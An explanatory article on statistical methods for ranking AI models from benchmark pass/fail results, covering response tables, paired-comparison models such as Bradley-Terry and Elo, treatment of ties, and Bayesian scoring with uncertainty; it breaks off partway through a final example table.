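# Ranking AI models from right and wrong answers with paired-comparison and rating models

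## The data: which model answered which question correctly

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually used to compare AI models. Researchers give every model the same questions, mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and rank the models by the results. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that write text one fragment at a time. The questions may come from mathematics contests, programming exercises or school examinations. A script can often mark the answers. For example, if the solution to a contest problem is a whole number, the script only has to check whether the model's final answer is that number.

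In the small example below, four imaginary models each attempt five questions twice. Each cell shows the results of the first and second attempts in order, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | First attempt | Second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 of 10 |
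| C | 1 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
| D | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 10 |

By total passes, the order is A, B, C, D. The first attempt alone puts A and B level and D ahead of C, while the second alone puts C ahead of B, even though the models and questions were the same both times. Counting all passes equally is also open to doubt. Every model passes question 1 both times, so that question doesn't help rank them, but only A ever passes question 5, so that pass might deserve extra credit.

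### The response table

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, arrange such data as a three-way table $R$, the response table. It covers $L$ models, $M$ questions and $N$ trials, where a trial is one independent attempt by a model at a question. Each entry is a single mark:

$$R_{lmn} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if model } l \text{ passes question } m \text{ on trial } n \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

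In the example, $L = 4$, $M = 5$ and $N = 2$, so the table has 40 entries. Real tables can be far larger. Hariri and colleagues had 20 models answer 30 contest problems 80 times each, which gives 48,000 entries for one contest. With $N = 1$, the table is the ordinary benchmark result, with one attempt per question.

A question-trial is one question on one numbered trial, together with every model's pass or fail on it, so the example has ten question-trials. A model's accuracy is the share of its question-trials that it passes, which is 0.8 for A. The trial number is only a label, so A's second attempt at a question is no more related to B's second attempt than to B's first.

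### Why the same model passes and then fails

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service program with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks a token other than the most likely one more than a third of the time. The temperature controls how random the choice is. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T = 2$. Many systems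 also apply a top-p rule, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and $T = 1$, the fourth token is dropped and the other three share its probability.

One such draw may matter little, but the model uses the chosen token when it computes the next set of scores, so an early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer. The answers that Hariri and colleagues collected, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, averaged about 15,000 tokens each, which gives two attempts many chances to diverge. A model with given settings has some probability of passing a given question, which we can estimate by repeating the trial.

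Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the most likely token, so in principle the same question produces the same answer every time. In practice, the answers can still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy answers changed with the type and number of graphics processors and with how many requests the machine handled together, though computing with more precise numbers helped a great deal. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three language models received identical prompts in 180 pairs of runs at temperature zero, and the raw output matched in only 100 pairs.

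A bigger difficulty is that a model's score under greedy decoding can differ widely from its average score when sampled. In the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 16 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination under greedy decoding. In 80 sampled trials, it never solved fewer than 19 and averaged between 22 and 23. On a harder contest, the closely related Phi-4-reasoning did better with greedy decoding, solving 14 of 30 problems compared with an average of about 11 when sampled. A greedy run therefore cannot replace the average of many samples if people will use the model with sampling switched on. Greedy decoding is also not always available. According to OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or top-p setting, so a tester cannot request greedy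 decoding from it.

### Complete tables and preference votes

The best-known public rankings of chatbots use a different kind of data, visitors' votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that the platform picks the two models, and the visitor then votes for one of the answers, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Each vote covers only two models and one visitor's prompt.

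Many pairs of models have never been compared directly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,374,996 votes on 129 models. Of the 8,256 possible pairs, 3,455 had been compared. Many of the compared pairs have few votes. In a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,650 pairs with at least 50 votes in which the voter picked a winner. More votes do not fill every gap. Arena reported a total of more than five million votes in February 2026, but it still retires models, and a model retired before another arrives is never compared with it.

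Among the pairs of models that are compared, some are also compared more often than others. Under its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena may sample new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes to compensate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses a simple version of this correction, giving a vote less weight the more often its pair occurs in the data. On Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, visitors can choose the pair themselves, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 19% of the votes with a winner came from that mode.

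A response table has no such gaps. Every model answers every question, so any two models share all $MN$ question-trials and can be compared directly. The most obvious reason to use a paired-comparison model is to estimate how models compare when they have rarely or never been compared directly. That reason doesn't apply to a complete benchmark, so anyone working with one needs a different reason to use such a model.

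Votes and marked answers also differ in what they measure. A vote for A over B doesn't show whether A's answer was correct, and voters' standards can change. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because voters had become harder to please. Among 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A pass on a question with an answer key means the same thing whenever the model earned it, as long as the questions and marking stay the same.

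### Strengths, likelihoods and priors

Statisticians compare models that are rarely compared directly by giving each one a strength, an unobserved number, and assuming that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths. Bakshi and colleagues call this "a strong promise". Once the data determine the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, they also determine the gap between A and C. The gap between A and C then gives a predicted result for a contest between them, even if the two have never been compared directly.

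The standard tool for estimating strengths from the results is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given a proposed set of hidden values. For example, model A passed 8 of its 10 question-trials. Suppose that all questions are equally hard and that A passes each with the same probability $p$. The likelihood is then $p^8(1-p)^2$, which is about 0.00098 for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0067, nearly seven times as much, for $p = 0.8$. The likelihood is highest at $p = 0.8$, so 0.8 is the maximum likelihood estimate. The same principle applies to strengths, except that a computer searches for the whole set of strengths at once.

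Maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite estimate when the data are one-sided. In the example, A passes five question-trials that D fails, and D passes none that A fails. If only these two models are compared, a wider gap between their strengths always makes the results more probable, so the estimated gap grows without limit. Hariri and colleagues cite this kind of instability as a reason to use a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the data come in. A prior that makes very large gaps improbable keeps the estimate finite.

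Priors have a milder effect when data are balanced. For model A's $p$, a flat prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 8 passes in 10, the most plausible value is still 0.8. The average of all values, weighted by how plausible each now is, is 9/12, or 0.75, as though A had one extra pass and one extra fail. After a thousand results, the prior would barely shift the average.

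### Kendall's tau-b

Comparing ranking methods requires a measure of how far two rankings agree. The usual choice is Kendall's tau-b, which goes through the models pair by pair:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P_{\text{same}} - P_{\text{opposite}}}{\sqrt{(P - t_1)(P - t_2)}}$$

Here $P_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $P_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. The total number of pairs for $L$ models is $P = L(L-1)/2$, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. The value runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

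The imaginary models supply an example. The first attempt alone gives A and B level, then D, then C. The total gives A, B, C, D, and it can serve as the reference ranking, the one against which to judge the other. There are six pairs. Both rankings agree on four of them (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D), they disagree on C and D, and the first has a tie between A and B. So

$$\tau_b = \frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{(6-1)(6-0)}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.55.$$

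If the first attempt had also put C ahead of D, the value would have been 0.91 instead of 1, because a ranking with a tie cannot fully match a ranking without one.

The meaning of a tau-b value depends on the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if there are no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers tau-b only from 1 to 0.989. Rankings from greedy decoding and sampling can differ by much more than one such swap. Across four mathematics contests, Hariri and colleagues compared the greedy ranking of their 20 models with the ranking from 80 sampled trials and found tau-b values between 0.635 and 0.768. Ignoring ties, these values mean that between 22 and 35 of the 190 pairs were in opposite order.

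### Where the methods come from

Almost all of the ranking methods come from outside AI. Ernst Zermelo published a model of paired comparisons in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Ameli and colleagues describe it as the basis of the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation uses to rate players. In educational testing, a good mark on an easy paper should not count the same as a good mark on a hard one, and Georg Rasch's work of 1960 led to models that estimate the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty together. In voting theory, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were already arguing in the 1780s about how to combine many people's rankings into one.

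All of these methods can start from the same response table, and *Scorio.jl* (Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary, 2026) presents a software package that works this way. The simplest method ranks models by accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model fits strengths to all wins and losses at once, whereas Elo and its successors Glicko and TrueSkill adjust ratings after every match. Item response theory, which grew out of Rasch's work, estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. Voting rules treat each question as a ballot on the models.

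The choice between accuracy and a paired-comparison model depends on what the ranking should measure. If it should measure the chance that a model passes a question from this benchmark, accuracy estimates that directly, and question 1 in the example counts as much as question 5. Question 1 has no effect if the ranking should instead measure how often a model beats a rival on questions that only one of them passes, because all four models passed it. Collecting more data does not remove the difference. Hariri and colleagues constructed a case in which accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model rank the same three models differently no matter how many trials are added.

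## Turning answers into matches between models

Each model answers a benchmark's questions alone, so applying Bradley-Terry or Elo requires deriving matches from the response table. The basic rule is that a model beats another on a question if it passes and the other fails. It is less obvious how to treat questions that both models pass or both fail, and how to pair the models' attempts at a question when each has several.

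### From passes to wins

On the first trial of question 3 in the four-model example, A and B passed while C and D failed. Four models form six pairs, so this question-trial gives six matches. A and B each beat both C and D. A and B tie because both passed, and C and D tie because both failed. In general, marks of $(1,0)$ for models $i$ and $j$ count as a win for $i$, $(0,1)$ as a loss for $i$, and $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ as ties.

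Hariri and colleagues add up the results over all questions and trials:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} R_{imn}\,(1-R_{jmn}), \qquad T_{ij} = MN - W_{ij} - W_{ji}$$

The product $R_{imn}(1-R_{jmn})$ equals 1 when $i$ passes and $j$ fails, and 0 otherwise, so $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beats $j$. $T_{ij}$ is the number of ties, the question-trials that neither model wins. In the example, A beats B three times, loses once and ties six times, so $W_{AB}=3$, $W_{BA}=1$ and $T_{AB}=6$. The three numbers add up to $MN$, which is 10 here.

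These totals leave out which other models passed each question. Suppose three models answer four questions once each. In one benchmark, a different pair of models passes each of the first three questions, and no model passes the fourth. In another, a different single model passes each of the first three questions, and all three models pass the fourth. Both benchmarks give every model two passes, and every pair of models one win each way and two ties, even though the questions differ in difficulty.

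The set form keeps this information. For each question-trial, it records the set of models that passed and ranks them above those that failed, with no order inside either group. Question-trials that all models pass or all models fail drop out because they rank no model above another. The Davidson-Luce model, a relative of Bradley-Terry for comparing whole groups, uses these sets, while the Bradley-Terry model needs only the totals.

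Elo and similar rating systems process matches one at a time, as a match stream, and the final Elo ratings can depend on the order. Unlike chess games, which have dates, matches derived from a benchmark have no natural order, so the software has to impose one. Scorio, a Python library from Hariri and colleagues, goes through all the questions on trial 1, then all the questions on trial 2, and so on. For each question in a trial, it takes the pairs in the order the user listed the models. In the example, the stream opens with six ties on question 1, which every model passed. The first decisive match is A's win over C on question 2. *Report Cards* (2024) derived matches in the same way from answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but shuffled them before computing Elo ratings.

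### The eight-question table

Hariri and colleagues constructed a small table of results for which accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model give different rankings. Three models, here called X, Y and Z, each answer eight questions once.

| Questions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **2** |

X beats Y on questions 3, 4 and 5, loses to Y on questions 1 and 2, and ties on the last three. Against Z, X wins on questions 3 to 8 and loses on the first two. Y beats Z on questions 6, 7 and 8 and never loses to it. They tie on the other five, passing two of them together and failing three together. The win matrix collects these counts, with the winner in the row and the loser in the column:

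$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Accuracy ranks the models X, Y, Z, but the Bradley-Terry model fitted to this table puts Y first. No smaller table with three models and one trial produces such a disagreement. Hariri and colleagues checked all 6,434 possible tables with up to seven questions, ignoring the order of the questions. The two methods gave the same ranking in all 1,506 tables where no two models had the same accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model had a single finite solution.

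### Head-to-head records follow accuracy

Y's first place cannot come from its matches against X, because X leads 3–2. This is no accident of the example. Let $C_i$ be the number of question-trials that model $i$ passes, and let $B_{ij}$ be the number that $i$ and $j$ both pass. Whenever $i$ passes, $j$ either fails, which gives $i$ a win, or passes too. The same is true of $j$'s passes, so

$$C_i = W_{ij} + B_{ij}, \qquad C_j = W_{ji} + B_{ij}.$$

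Subtracting one from the other removes the shared passes:

$$W_{ij} - W_{ji} = C_i - C_j$$

The difference between wins and losses equals the difference in correct answers. For X and Y, $3-2 = 6-5$. A more accurate model therefore always wins more matches than it loses against a less accurate one.

Head-to-head majorities therefore cannot form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. If X led Y, Y led Z and Z led X, then X would need more correct answers than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, which is impossible. This argument requires a complete table. On a voting site, the comparison between X and Y involves different prompts and voters from the comparison between Y and Z, so a cycle is possible.

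### Which questions produce decisive matches

If $k$ of $L$ models pass a question-trial, each of them beats each of the $L-k$ models that fail. The question-trial therefore produces $k(L-k)$ decisive matches. With 20 models, which form 190 pairs, the numbers are:

| Models that pass | Decisive matches | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0 | 190 |
| 1 or 19 | 19 | 171 |
| 5 or 15 | 75 | 115 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |

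A question that half of the models pass produces more than five times as many decisive matches as one that a single model passes. Questions that every model passes or every model fails produce none.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, supplements accuracy with Bradley-Terry ratings based only on decisive matches. One reason it gives is that an accuracy score counts a question that all 29 tested models answer correctly as much as one that only the best model can solve. It suggests that the ratings handle differences in question difficulty automatically.

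The match counts support only part of that claim. Suppose a model has 19 rivals, and $r$ of them pass a question. The model gets $19-r$ wins if it passes and $r$ losses if it fails, and its other matches on that question are not decisive. Passing instead of failing therefore improves its wins minus losses by 19, however hard the question is. If no rival passes, the whole difference comes from wins gained, and if every rival passes, it comes from losses avoided. So ranking models by total wins minus total losses gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Difficulty can change the order only if a method uses the matches in some other way, as Bradley-Terry does.

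*DiagnosticIQ* also reports that Llama 3.1 405B has a high accuracy for its rating because it answers many easy questions but loses comparisons with models that solve harder ones. However, if accuracy counts every question equally, a model always wins more matches than it loses against a less accurate rival. It wins one match for each question that only it passes and loses one for each question that only the rival passes, however hard the questions are. The explanation therefore has to involve the results against several rivals together.

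### What to do with ties

The table for 20 models also shows how common ties are. Even when exactly half of the models pass, 90 of the 190 matches are ties, so at least 47% of all matches between 20 models must be ties. Scorio offers three policies for them in its rating systems:

- **Skip:** ignore all ties.
- **Draw:** count every tie as half a win for each model.
- **Both-correct draw:** count a tie as a draw if both models passed, and ignore it if both failed.

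*DiagnosticIQ* skips ties, on the grounds that they "carry no signal". *CO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on designing algorithms, counts them as half-wins, but its scores are graded, so a tie there means that two models earned the same score. By default, Scorio uses the both-correct policy for Elo and Glicko and skips ties for TrueSkill.

The choice greatly affects the eight-question table. The following percentages are the first model's share of the matches that count, with a draw worth half a win.

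| Pair | Wins–losses | Both pass | Both fail | Skip | Draw | Both-correct draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 3–2 | 3 | 0 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| X against Z | 6–2 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Y against Z | 3–0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 69% | 80% |

Y beats Z in three of their eight matches and ties the other five, so how strong its record looks depends on how the ties are interpreted. Skipping ties gives Y a perfect record against Z, while X wins only 75% of its matches. Counting ties as draws gives X the better record against Z.

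Counting every tie as a draw has a surprising consequence. Since wins, losses and ties add up to $MN$, and wins minus losses equal the difference in correct answers,

$$\frac{W_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}T_{ij}}{MN} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_i - a_j}{2},$$

where $a_i = C_i/(MN)$ is the accuracy of model $i$. X's accuracy is 0.75 and Y's is 0.625, so X's share against Y is $0.5 + 0.125/2$, or about 56%, as in the table. A model's share against any rival depends only on their two accuracies. A method that works solely from these shares receives no information about the models beyond their accuracy, however elaborate its mathematics.

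Skipping ties does use extra information about how often two models get different results. Whether that information is useful depends on why models tie. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, notes that most rating systems count a tie as half a win and half a loss, even though strong chess players draw with each other more often than weak ones do. Ties on benchmarks follow a different pattern. Suppose that all questions are equally hard and two models answer independently. The models tie on 82% of questions if each passes 90% of the time, nearly always because both pass, and also if each passes 10% of the time, nearly always because both fail. If each passes half the time, they tie on only 50%.

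The both-correct policy counts almost every tie between the two strong models and ignores almost every tie between the two weak ones. A shared pass may show that the question was too easy, just as a shared fail may show that it was too hard. This weakens one possible argument for the policy, that only a shared pass is evidence of the models' skill.

Preference votes give some evidence on whether draws should change ratings, though these draws are visitors' judgments rather than matching marks. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% of each set were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them, using Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates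 after every vote. Leaving the ratings unchanged after draws raised the share of correct predictions by between 0.5% and 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system, even though draws were still among the results to predict. Dropping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Draws seemed to depend more on the prompt than on the models. In a sample of 3,000 votes, Tang and colleagues found draws 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest. A small gap between two models' ratings barely raised the chance of a draw. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a different pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, closely matched pairs drew more often, with a correlation of −0.575 between the draw rate and the size of the winning margin. The two analyses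 measure closeness differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open how much a draw reveals about two models' relative strength.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also warns that discarding ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are. In the four-model example, A's share against B is 75% if ties are skipped but 60% if they count as draws.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the case for skipping ties is strongest if the aim is to predict which of two models will pass when only one does. If the aim is to compare how often the models pass, counting ties as draws gives the right gaps, but accuracy also does this with less work.

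### Many matches from few answers

The number of matches can make a benchmark look more informative than it is. In each contest that Hariri and colleagues used, each of the 190 pairs of models is compared on the same 2,400 question-trials, so 48,000 answers produce $190 \times 2{,}400 = 456{,}000$ matches. Each answer is used in 19 of them.

These matches are not independent. On the first trial of question 5 in the four-model example, only A passes, so it beats B, C and D. On the second trial, all four models fail, so A's three matches are ties. One lucky answer can therefore add three wins at once, or as many as 19 with 20 models. Some combinations of results are also impossible. In a real tournament, X can beat Y and Y can beat Z, but this can't happen on one question-trial because Y would have to fail the question to lose to X and pass it to beat Z.

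Adding models widens the gap between the number of answers and the number of matches. With 40 models, the same contest would have twice as many answers (96,000) but more than four times as many matches (about 1.87 million). Counting each pair in both directions can inflate the total further. *Report Cards* describes 16,320 comparisons among 17 models, or 272 per question, but 17 models form only 136 pairs, so the total counts each pair twice. *DiagnosticIQ* reports 633,252 wins and losses among 29 models, also from far fewer answers.

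Treating every match as a separate piece of evidence therefore understates the uncertainty in the ranking. A common remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, allowing repeats within each sample, and recomputes the ranking each time to see how much it varies. Each sample should consist of whole questions, with all their trials and matches, because the results of matches on the same question are correlated. Drawing individual matches would ignore this correlation and the fact that all 456,000 matches come from just 30 questions.

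### Which attempts to compare

The definition of $W_{ij}$ compares each trial of one model with the same-numbered trial of another. When the models sample their answers independently, this pairing is arbitrary. On question 4 of the four-model example, A fails and then passes, while B passes and then fails, so each wins one match. If B's two attempts were listed in the opposite order, both matches would be ties, and A's overall record against B would change from 3–1 with six ties to 2–0 with eight.

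A's wins exceed its losses by 2 in both cases, because relabelling the trials doesn't change how many questions each model passes. A's share also stays at 60% if ties count as draws. If ties are skipped, however, relabelling raises A's share from 75% to 100%, so the result depends on an arbitrary numbering.

The problem shrinks as the number of trials grows. Suppose two models each pass every one of 30 questions on exactly 40 of 80 trials. If the trials are paired at random, each model beats the other about 600 times on average, with a standard deviation of only about 12. With one trial per question, only one pairing is possible, so the problem doesn't arise.

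One way to remove the arbitrariness is to compare every attempt by one model with every attempt by the other on the same question. Let $c_{im}$ be the number of trials on which model $i$ passes question $m$. Model $i$ then wins $c_{im}(N-c_{jm})$ of the $N^2$ comparisons on that question. Dividing by $N$ puts the total back on the scale of $W_{ij}$:

$$\overline{W}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_{im}\,(N - c_{jm})$$

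This is the average of $W_{ij}$ over all possible pairings of the trials. For A against B, it gives 2.5 wins and 0.5 losses, halfway between the two records above. In the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, this average would cover more than 36 million comparisons per contest, although the formula needs only the pass counts. The extra comparisons remove the effect of how the trials are numbered, but they add no new evidence about the models because they use the same answers.

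Another approach, from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, is to pair answers that the models generate using the same random numbers to choose tokens. Two identical copies of a model would then always give the same answer and tie. With independent sampling, if each copy passed half the time, each would beat the other on a quarter of the question-trials. Sharing the random numbers changes how often the models differ, but not their average pass rates.

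Sharing random numbers between models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare their accuracy. If it makes two models tend to pass and fail together, the gap between their scores varies less from trial to trial. In tests with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions about accuracy. For preference comparisons, they proved that sharing random numbers can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited samples. Any method that skips ties on answers marked right or wrong has a similar weakness, because the fraction of decisive matches a model wins depends on how the randomness is shared. The technique also requires control over the models' random draws, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that the models have the same token vocabulary.

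A simpler rule compares pass counts. Model $i$ beats model $j$ on question $m$ if $c_{im} > c_{jm}$, and the two tie if the counts are equal. Scorio uses this rule for its voting methods. Each pair of models then has one match per question, so 20 models and 30 questions give 5,700 matches regardless of the number of trials. The numbering of the trials no longer matters. In the four-model example, A beats B on questions 3 and 5, and they tie on the other three.

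This rule ignores the size of a win. Passing a question 80 times against 0 counts the same as passing it 40 times against 39. Suppose one model passes three questions 80, 39 and 39 times, and its rival passes them 0, 40 and 40 times. The first model has 158 passes and the rival has 80, but the rival wins two questions to one. Head-to-head majorities based on pass counts can therefore disagree with accuracy, and they can form cycles. With a single trial, every pass count is 0 or 1, so this rule, the all-pairings formula and the original $W_{ij}$ all give the same matches.

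## Ranking by the share of correct answers

Ranking by accuracy requires no matches. If a model passes question $m$ on $c_m$ of its $N$ trials, its accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m$$

### The case for accuracy

Accuracy directly estimates the chance that a model correctly answers a question drawn at random from the benchmark, and the estimate approaches the true chance as the number of trials grows. Hariri and colleagues use accuracy as their reference ranking partly because it has this direct meaning. The estimate applies only to the benchmark's questions, and a different set could give a different result.

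Accuracy also relies on few assumptions. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, it does not assume a formula for the probability that one model beats another. It remains a fair estimate when some questions are much harder than others and when the models tend to fail the same ones.

Unlike a rank, an accuracy score also measures how well a model did without reference to other models. On the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the 20 models that Hariri and colleagues tested had average accuracies between 8% and 55%. Even the best model failed almost half of its attempts, and a list of ranks would not show that the contest was this hard.

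A model's accuracy also doesn't change when someone tests another model. In the eight-question example, X is more accurate than Y whether or not Z is included. The Bradley-Terry model ranks Y first, but it would rank X first without Z. Anyone choosing between X and Y could reasonably object to a ranking that depends on Z.

### Adding uncertainty with Bayes@N

A bare percentage doesn't show how much it might change with more trials. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, address this with a method called Bayes@N. It starts with a flat prior for each question. After $c_m$ passes in $N$ trials, the weighted average of the possible chances of passing is

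$$q_m = \frac{c_m + 1}{N + 2}.$$

The model's score is the average of these values over all questions, called the posterior mean $\mu$. The posterior standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the remaining uncertainty:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{m} q_m(1-q_m)}{N+3}}$$

In the four-model example, A passes questions 1 to 3 twice and questions 4 and 5 once. Its values of $q_m$ are therefore 0.75 three times and 0.5 twice, which gives $\mu = 0.65$ and $\sigma \approx 0.092$. The same calculation for the other models gives:

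| Model | Accuracy | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.092 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.092 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.092 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.089 |

A single flat prior for all ten of A's results gave 0.75 earlier. Bayes@N gives 0.65 because it uses a separate prior for each of the five questions. Together, these priors add five passes and five fails to A's record, making 13 passes in 20.

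The scores have moved towards one half, but the order is the same. Substituting the definition of accuracy into the formula for $\mu$ shows why:

$$\mu = \frac{1 + Na}{N + 2}$$

When every model has the same number of trials, the same formula applies to all of them, and a higher accuracy always gives a higher $\mu$. With two trials the formula halves the gap between any two models, and with 80 it shrinks the gap by about 2%. If the numbers of trials differ, a less accurate model can get a higher $\mu$. A model that passes every question on a single trial gets $\mu = 0.667$, while one that passes 70% of its question-trials over 80 trials gets 0.695.

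The posterior mean with a flat prior gives the same ranking as counting correct answers, as Hariri, Samandar and colleagues prove. The stability they report for Bayes@N is an advantage over pass@k, a score discussed below, not over accuracy. With few trials, accuracy is also the better number to publish, because after one trial $\mu$ can only lie between one third and two thirds.

The useful addition is $\sigma$. To compare two models, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues divide the gap between their scores by the combined uncertainty:

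$$z = \frac{|\mu - \mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}}$$

With many questions, we can use the normal distribution to convert $z$ into the probability that the two models are in the right order. A $z$ of 1.645 corresponds to 95%. In the example, $z$ is 0.77 for A and B, or about 78%, and 1.95 for A and D, or about 97%. These percentages are rough because there are only five questions. They also apply only to those five, since $\sigma$ measures random variation between trials and not variation from the choice of questions.

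Ranking two models with similar accuracy can take many trials. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues compared two simulated models on 30 questions, with true average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, the better model scored higher in 83.7% of the runs. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question.

A ranking can show this uncertainty by letting models share a rank. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues order the models by $\mu$ and give two neighbours the same rank if their $z$ is below 1.645. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, this gave 20 models only 11 distinct ranks, even after 80 trials. But in the four-model example, no two neighbours differ enough, so all four models share first place, even though A and D differ with about 97% confidence. Reporting the confidence for each pair avoids this problem.

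### Using a greedy answer as an extra trial

Bayes@N can also start from earlier results instead of a flat prior alone. It adds each earlier pass or fail to the count for that question, as a pseudo-count. Hariri and colleagues do this with one greedy answer per question. If a model passes a share $g$ of the questions under greedy decoding, its score becomes

$$\mu = \frac{1 + g + Na}{N + 3}.$$

The greedy answers carry the same weight as one sampled trial, so they make up half of the evidence when $N = 1$ and 1/81 of it when $N = 80$.

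The choice of prior can greatly change the estimated gap between two models. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to medium reasoning effort, averaged 75.5% over 80 sampled trials, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 75.3%. Their greedy scores were 80% and 53%. If each model had one sampled trial that matched its average, their estimated scores would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point with the flat prior and by nearly seven points with the greedy prior.

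The extra answers can make a ranking based on few trials more stable, but they change what it measures, because the score combines greedy and sampled answers. In experiments by Hariri and colleagues, the extra answers brought single-trial rankings closer to the reference ranking on three contests and moved them further from it on a fourth, the hardest.

The prior must contain each model's own greedy results. Scorio also accepts one set of prior results shared by all models, but a shared prior adds the same amount to every posterior mean, so it cannot change the models' order.

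Other earlier results, such as those of a model's previous version, can also serve as a prior. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues simulated this by randomly updating eight artificial models. A few old results per question improved the ranking when the updated models had few trials. Using 16 old results per question helped at first but hurt the ranking as new trials accumulated, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

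### Ranking by a lower bound

A cautious user may prefer a model that is very likely to be good over one that merely has the best estimate. Scorio can rank by a low point in the range of plausible scores, such as the level that the true score exceeds with about 95% probability:

$$\text{lower bound} = \mu - 1.645\,\sigma$$

This can reverse the ranking by accuracy. Suppose two models, Steady and Erratic, each answer ten questions ten times. Steady passes the same six questions every time and never passes the other four, for 60 passes in total. Erratic passes eight of the questions six times each and the other two seven times each, for 62 in total.

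| Model | Accuracy | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.583 | 0.024 | 0.543 |
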